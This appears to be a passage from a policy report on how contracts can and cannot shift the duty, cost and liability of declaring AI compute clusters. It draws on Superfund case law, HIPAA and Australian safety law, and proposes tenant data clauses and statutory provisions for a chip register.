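Whichever company must legally declare a cluster, the companies at the site will try to shift the burden by contract. Suppose a law requires Oracle to declare the chips at Abilene. Oracle hires a consultancy to prepare the filing, and OpenAI agrees to pay for it. The consultancy leaves out 10,000 chips, and the authority fines Oracle. Oracle may be able to recover the money from the consultancy, but it can't make the authority fine the consultancy instead.

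People who talk about "responsibility" for a declaration can mean any of four things, and a contract affects each one differently.

| | Can a contract move it? | What stays with the declarant |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to file | No | The authority can still demand the declaration from it |
| Work of preparing the filing | Yes | It has to check the work before it files |
| Cost of the filing | Yes | It pays if the other company doesn't |
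| Liability for errors | Only the financial loss, and not always that | The fine, any criminal charge and the duty to correct the filing |

Australian workplace safety law makes a similar split. A clause that transfers a safety duty to another company is invalid, according to Safe Work Australia's *Principles that apply to WHS duties* (2023). Companies that share a duty can still nominate one of them to do the work, but each must confirm that it is going as agreed. On that model, Crusoe could let Oracle write its declaration but would have to read it before it was submitted. Even when a designated representative files reports under the US greenhouse-gas rules, those reports bind every owner.

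### The Superfund precedent

Courts have ruled for decades on what companies can shift by contract under Superfund, the 1980 American law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites. The law makes several groups liable for a cleanup, including the site's present owner and operator and whoever owned or ran it when the waste was dumped. Cleanups can be enormously expensive, so companies try to pass on the cost when they buy and sell land.

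Section 107(e)(1), in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, has two sentences on such contracts. The first provides that "no indemnification, hold harmless, or similar agreement or conveyance shall be effective to ..." the liability to anyone else. The second provides that nothing in the subsection bars an agreement "to insure, hold harmless, or indemnify a party" for the same liability. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, so the first sentence seems to forbid what the second allows.

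*So Sue Me* (Conrad 1996), a survey of the case law by a lawyer for the American chemical industry, reports that courts mostly settled this early. They read the first sentence as protecting the government's claim, and the second as letting a liable company arrange for someone else to bear the final cost. The government can still sue the company, which then collects from whoever promised to cover the cost.

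Some trial courts disagreed. Harley-Davidson had bought a factory in 1981, found contamination there and sued the previous owners, who replied that the purchase agreements had dealt with the matter. In *Harley-Davidson, Inc. v. Minstar, Inc* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin held that liable companies could not shift the liability among themselves, because the first sentence forbids a transfer to "any other person" and the usual reading left that ban with no effect. An appeals court reversed the ruling a year later and enforced the indemnity, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Harley-Davidson, Inc. v. Minstar, Inc* (1994). Conrad thought the trial courts' reading would have discouraged cleanups, since a buyer willing to restore a site would want a limit on what it might owe.

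Contracts can shift large sums between companies. A zinc smelter at Palmerton, Pennsylvania, had left about 30 million tons of residue, and estimates for sealing it in cement exceeded $50 million. When Horsehead Industries bought the operation in 1981, it promised to take over the seller's environmental obligations. It later tried to recover part of the cleanup cost from Paramount, the seller's successor. In *Horsehead Industries, Inc. v. Paramount Communications, Inc.* (2001), the Third Circuit blocked the claim because a New York court had already held that the promise covered these costs. The Third Circuit also noted that the seller remains liable to the government despite such a promise.

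According to a memo included in the Palmerton contract, companies' duty under Superfund to report certain waste sites "survives the transfer of the site". Past owners who had disposed of waste there had to report it, as did present owners. The memo was legal advice rather than a ruling, but the same rule would suit clusters. A company that sells a cluster should still have to answer for the periods when it ran the cluster.

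Congress used the same two rules for oil spills, but drafted them more clearly, so its version would be the better text to copy. In the U.S. Code's *Indemnification agreements*, one paragraph allows indemnities and a separate one, headed "Liability not transferred", protects the government's claim.

The Superfund analogy works well for the duty to file but less well for fines, because Superfund is mainly about money. The government gets its cleanup whether the liable company or someone else pays. But a register is meant to collect information, and if Oracle left out 10,000 chips, they would still be missing after OpenAI paid the fine. Superfund indemnities also often cover damage that has already happened. A promise to pay a future fine is more dangerous because it can influence whether the declarant files at all.

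### Paying somebody else's fine

A large tenant could tell an operator not to file and promise to cover any fine. Some of Europe's biggest data centre tenants have reportedly told operators not to file. A tenant that also covered the fine would be paying for secrecy, and a company that had spent billions of dollars on a cluster would hardly notice €50,000, the maximum fine in the German bill.

American law only partly limits indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Many states refuse to enforce them for certain intentional or wilful misconduct, according to Jones Day's *Navigating Indemnity Disputes* (2023). Those states would probably refuse to enforce an indemnity for a deliberate failure to file, but not for a careless one. In Britain, businesses in regulated industries commonly make their suppliers cover fines that the suppliers cause, a lawyer told Out-Law in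 *Ofcom ruling shows importance of indemnifying against regulatory fines in outsourcing agreements*.

Beerman Realty hired a firm to remove asbestos from a building before its demolition, and another contractor hired the same firm for a second building. Inspectors found violations at both. Beerman paid the federal government a $10,000 penalty, then sued the firm for that sum and about $53,000 in legal fees. In *Beerman Realty Co. v. Alloyd Asbestos Abatement Co* (1995), Judge Brogan of the Ohio Court of Appeals refused to award either sum. He reasoned that an owner that could recover its penalty would have little incentive to choose a dependable contractor and supervise the work.

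But the record contained no written indemnity, and the other two judges would have enforced one. Judge Young argued that an owner presumably pays extra for such a promise and so has a reason to find a financially sound contractor, and that the contractor has more reason to do the job properly.

Several Australian states have gone further than Judge Brogan. Queensland has made it an offence to enter into, provide or benefit from an arrangement that covers a workplace safety fine, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Prohibition on insurance covering work health and safety penalties*. Victoria's *Occupational Health and Safety Act 2004* (AustLII) makes such terms void. A South Australian provision, *Contracting out prohibited* (AustLII), makes it an offence even to propose that someone else reimburse a penalty. Lawmakers need to be this explicit because it is unclear, according to the law firm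 Mallesons, whether a general ban on contracting out of safety duties also prevents indemnities for fines.

A total ban on passing fines on by contract would go too far for clusters. If a tenant gives its landlord a false chip count and the landlord is fined for repeating it, the tenant ought to pay in the end. The law could void any promise to cover a declarant's fine for not filing or for knowingly filing false information, and still let a declarant recover losses caused by another company's bad data. Some tenants would disguise the payment as higher rent, which officials would rarely detect, so the fines also need to be large enough to deter violations.

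### The clauses a landlord or cloud provider would need

Law firms already draft similar clauses for export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advises companies that host other people's chips to ask for warranties, indemnities, audit rights, regular certifications and a right to end the lease. A declarant would need six clauses:

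- **Supply of data.** The tenant gives the chips' type, number, serial numbers and links on a fixed form, say 30 days before each filing is due.
- **Accuracy.** The tenant warrants that the list is complete. A general promise to obey the law isn't enough, because it doesn't commit the tenant to any particular number of chips.
- **Audit.** An independent auditor may count the machines and tell the landlord only whether the list is right.
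- **Hardware changes.** The tenant gives notice before it adds, removes or reconnects chips. Under the MIRI draft's 14-day rule for transfers, the declarant would need to hear at least three weeks ahead.
- **Subleases.** Every tenant puts the same terms into its own contracts with anyone who rents from it.
- **Termination.** The landlord can end the lease if the tenant breaks the other clauses.

The table is written for a landlord whose tenant rents space, but most of it also applies to a cloud provider whose customer rents computing. The provider already knows what hardware it has, so it needs less information from the customer, mainly who is using the machines and what for.

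| Clause | The tenant is stronger | It refuses to comply | It becomes insolvent | It is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of data | It strikes the clause out or promises only "reasonable efforts" | A lawsuit would probably outlast several 90-day updates | The staff who kept the inventory may have left | A local court may be unable to reach the records |
| Accuracy | It promises only that it knows of no errors | Without a warranty, the landlord may have no claim over a false list | The landlord joins the queue of creditors | The landlord may need a foreign court to collect damages |
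| Audit | It accepts one visit a year, with long notice | The auditor can't enter the cage | The auditor can count chips, but nobody can explain them | The auditor can count chips, but the records are elsewhere |
| Hardware changes | It gives notice afterwards | The facility operator may still spot a delivery | Lenders may remove the chips without telling anyone | Engineers can change the network remotely, unseen |
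| Subleases | It agrees for new customers only | The landlord hears nothing from below that link | Its customers' promises may be worth little to the landlord | Each foreign link may bring in another legal system |
| Termination | It removes the clause | The landlord can end the lease but loses the rent | Insolvency law may delay or block termination | The landlord can still cut off the power |

Some of these problems have partial remedies. A landlord can take a deposit from a small or foreign tenant, and it can keep each quarter's inventory so that its latest list is at most 90 days old if the tenant becomes insolvent. A contract gives a landlord little protection against a tenant with more bargaining power, because that tenant decides the terms.

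Conrad found that indemnities often have a cap and a time limit, such as a year after a sale. The authority might discover an undeclared hall of chips three years later, when the indemnity has expired. A landlord should ask for an indemnity that lasts as long as the authority can impose a fine.

Termination is nominally the strongest clause but probably the least useful. Greenberg Traurig wants it to make all the remaining rent due at once, which a small tenant might accept but a hyperscaler surely wouldn't. WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026) advises that termination rights take into account how hard data centres are to replace. A landlord with one tenant in a purpose-built hall would find that tenant just as hard to replace, so its threat to end the lease over missing paperwork isn't very credible.

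According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Changes in the HITECH Act of 2009*, US health privacy law once required a hospital or insurer that learned of a contractor's serious breach to try to fix it and, if that failed, to end the contract. If it couldn't reasonably end the contract, it had to tell the government. A landlord could have the same duty when a tenant fails to provide data. If it couldn't reasonably end the lease, it would report the missing data to the authority and could keep the tenant while the authority dealt with the problem.

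### Leases older than the law

Contracts work best when they are signed after the law exists. A landlord can then refuse a tenant that rejects the data clause, if others want the space. Once a lease is signed, the tenant can decline a new clause or ask for lower rent in return. A 15-year lease signed in 2025 runs until 2040, so waiting for renewals would leave some of the largest clusters without a data clause for most of their working lives.

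DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies, told the European Commission that existing contract clauses made colocation reporting harder, and asked it not to require tenants' data until 2026. Many retail colocation contracts would expire within those two years, but the delay would make little difference to a lease with more than ten years left.

An old lease may contain a broad promise to cover the landlord's liabilities, and American courts have had to decide whether such promises apply to laws passed later. Conrad found that they usually do if the wording clearly includes all possible future liabilities. In 2015, an appeals court held that a 1920 contract barred a Superfund claim because one company had agreed to operate a coke plant "without liability of any character" beyond what the contract listed (Peckar & Abramson, *Seventh Circuit Finds Superfund Liability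 Limited by Release Signed in 1920*, 2015).

Broad contract wording doesn't always shift liability. Fina bought a Texas refinery from BP in 1973 and promised to cover "all claims" arising from it after the sale. It later found pollution that BP and ARCO had partly caused, and spent over $14 million investigating and cleaning it up. In *Fina, Inc. v. ARCO* (2000), the Fifth Circuit held that the promise did not protect BP. Delaware law, which governed the contract, required clear wording to make one company pay for another's fault, and the court applied the same test to liability without fault.

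Old clauses may therefore settle who pays for a declaration, depending on their wording and the governing law. They are much less likely to oblige anyone to supply the data for it. A court can read "all liabilities" to include a new kind of cost, but it would struggle to read those words as a promise to hand over a list of serial numbers every quarter.

### Companies outside the contract

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. The joint venture that owns the Abilene buildings leases them to Oracle, which has a contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI withheld a fact, the joint venture would probably have to complain to Oracle and hope that Oracle's contract required OpenAI to disclose it. The state isn't a party to either agreement, so it normally couldn't enforce their data clauses.

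In a Superfund case involving two smelters, CBS Operations had promised to indemnify TCI, which accepted that it was the successor to one smelter's operator. Cyprus Amax, the company liable for the other smelter, wanted the court to treat CBS Operations as an operator too. According to a lawyer's commentary on JD Supra, the court refused because the promise concerned only the two companies that had made it. By the same logic, a tenant's promise to file on its landlord's behalf would not make the tenant answerable to the authority.

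Lawmakers can change that result. According to the same commentary, Massachusetts imposes liability on anyone "legally responsible" for a release of hazardous material, which arguably includes a company that has given an indemnity. A declaration law could similarly let the authority fine a company that agreed to prepare a filing and did it badly, while keeping the declarant liable. This would make outside preparers more careful, though some would charge more or turn down the work.

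### What the statute has to add

The most important addition is a direct duty on tenants to supply data. US health privacy law shows why contracts alone may not be enough. The law originally applied to hospitals' contractors only through their contracts, and officials could not enforce it against them. In 2009, Congress applied the rules and penalties to contractors directly. In 2013, officials extended the duties to subcontractors, and whether a company counted as a contractor no longer depended on whether it had signed an agreement with the hospital, according to Jones Day (2019).

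Contracts still have a role under HIPAA. Each agreement down the chain must be at least as strict as the one above it, but hospitals don't need contracts with their contractors' subcontractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final HIPAA Rules Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates and Subcontractors*. A cluster law could work the same way, so that a reseller would still have to comply even if the cloud company forgot to put the data clause in their contract.

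Both sides could abuse a direct duty. A tenant might send its data late or in an unusable format, so the law needs a standard form, a deadline and a separate fine. A landlord might ask for more than the register requires to learn about its tenant's business. DIGITALEUROPE warned that even the number of racks could help competitors work out what hardware a company uses.

To avoid this, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) proposed a confidential platform run by the Commission, on which landlord and tenant would each enter data for the same site without seeing the other's. This would suit clusters well, but a landlord shouldn't be liable for figures it can't check because it isn't allowed to see them. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted at least a full calendar year to adapt once the platform was ready, much longer than the 120 days the MIRI draft allows for a first register.

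The second addition is a provision that overrides confidentiality clauses. EUDCA has warned that another EU regulation, on security measures and incidents, could cause colocation operators to breach their confidentiality agreements. British companies had similar worries about contracts and non-disclosure agreements, according to Capacity's *Managing national and international data centre reporting requirements in 2025*. Many such clauses already allow disclosures that the law requires, but they may not allow a landlord to report a suspected cluster without being asked.

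A carelessly drafted override would let a company use a declaration as a pretext to pass on its customers' secrets, or let officials collect information for other purposes. The override should therefore apply only to the facts listed in the law and only to disclosures to the authority, and officials who leak those facts should face penalties. It also can't cancel a duty under another country's law, so a Singaporean cloud company operating in Malaysia might still face a claim in Singapore.

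Companies and employees who disclose also need protection from retaliation. A landlord that reports its largest tenant could face a lawsuit or a cancelled contract, and an engineer could be fired. The law can forbid such retaliation and provide compensation, but it can't make a tenant renew its lease, so a landlord whose contract is about to expire will still have a reason to keep quiet.

Some people would misuse this protection. A landlord expecting to lose a tenant might file a report so that the tenant's departure looked like revenge, and a competitor might send in false tips. The law should protect only reports made to the authority in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and it should let a tenant end a contract for reasons it had documented before the report.

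The last addition is a defence for a declarant who reasonably relied on another company's data. Under Superfund, the US law on contaminated sites, an owner can escape liability if a third party alone caused the pollution, but generally not if that party had a contractual relationship with the owner. A declaration law that copied this rule would make a landlord liable for every false figure from a tenant, including figures about machines in a cage the landlord is not allowed to open. Australian safety law is more lenient and lets a company rely on an expert contractor if it takes reasonable steps to verify the work.

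If companies are punished only for violations they know about, they may prefer not to know. When Congress wrote the Clean Air Act's penalties, a House committee rejected a rule that punished only "knowing" violations because it would have given owners a reason to stay ignorant. The committee instead wanted courts to consider an owner's knowledge when setting the fine. That approach is sensible for facts a declarant can find out for itself, but when only the tenant can see the facts, even a smaller fine would punish the landlord for the tenant's lie.

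The defence should therefore cover only errors in another company's data, not a failure to file. The declarant would have to show that it had requested the data in writing, named the source in its filing, compared the data with its own records and corrected any error it later found. A facility operator would lose the defence if it passed on a chip count far too low for the power use recorded on its own meters. It would also lose the defence if it relied on a sister company or a shell company set up to supply the numbers, because otherwise a corporate group could use one member's false data to excuse another.
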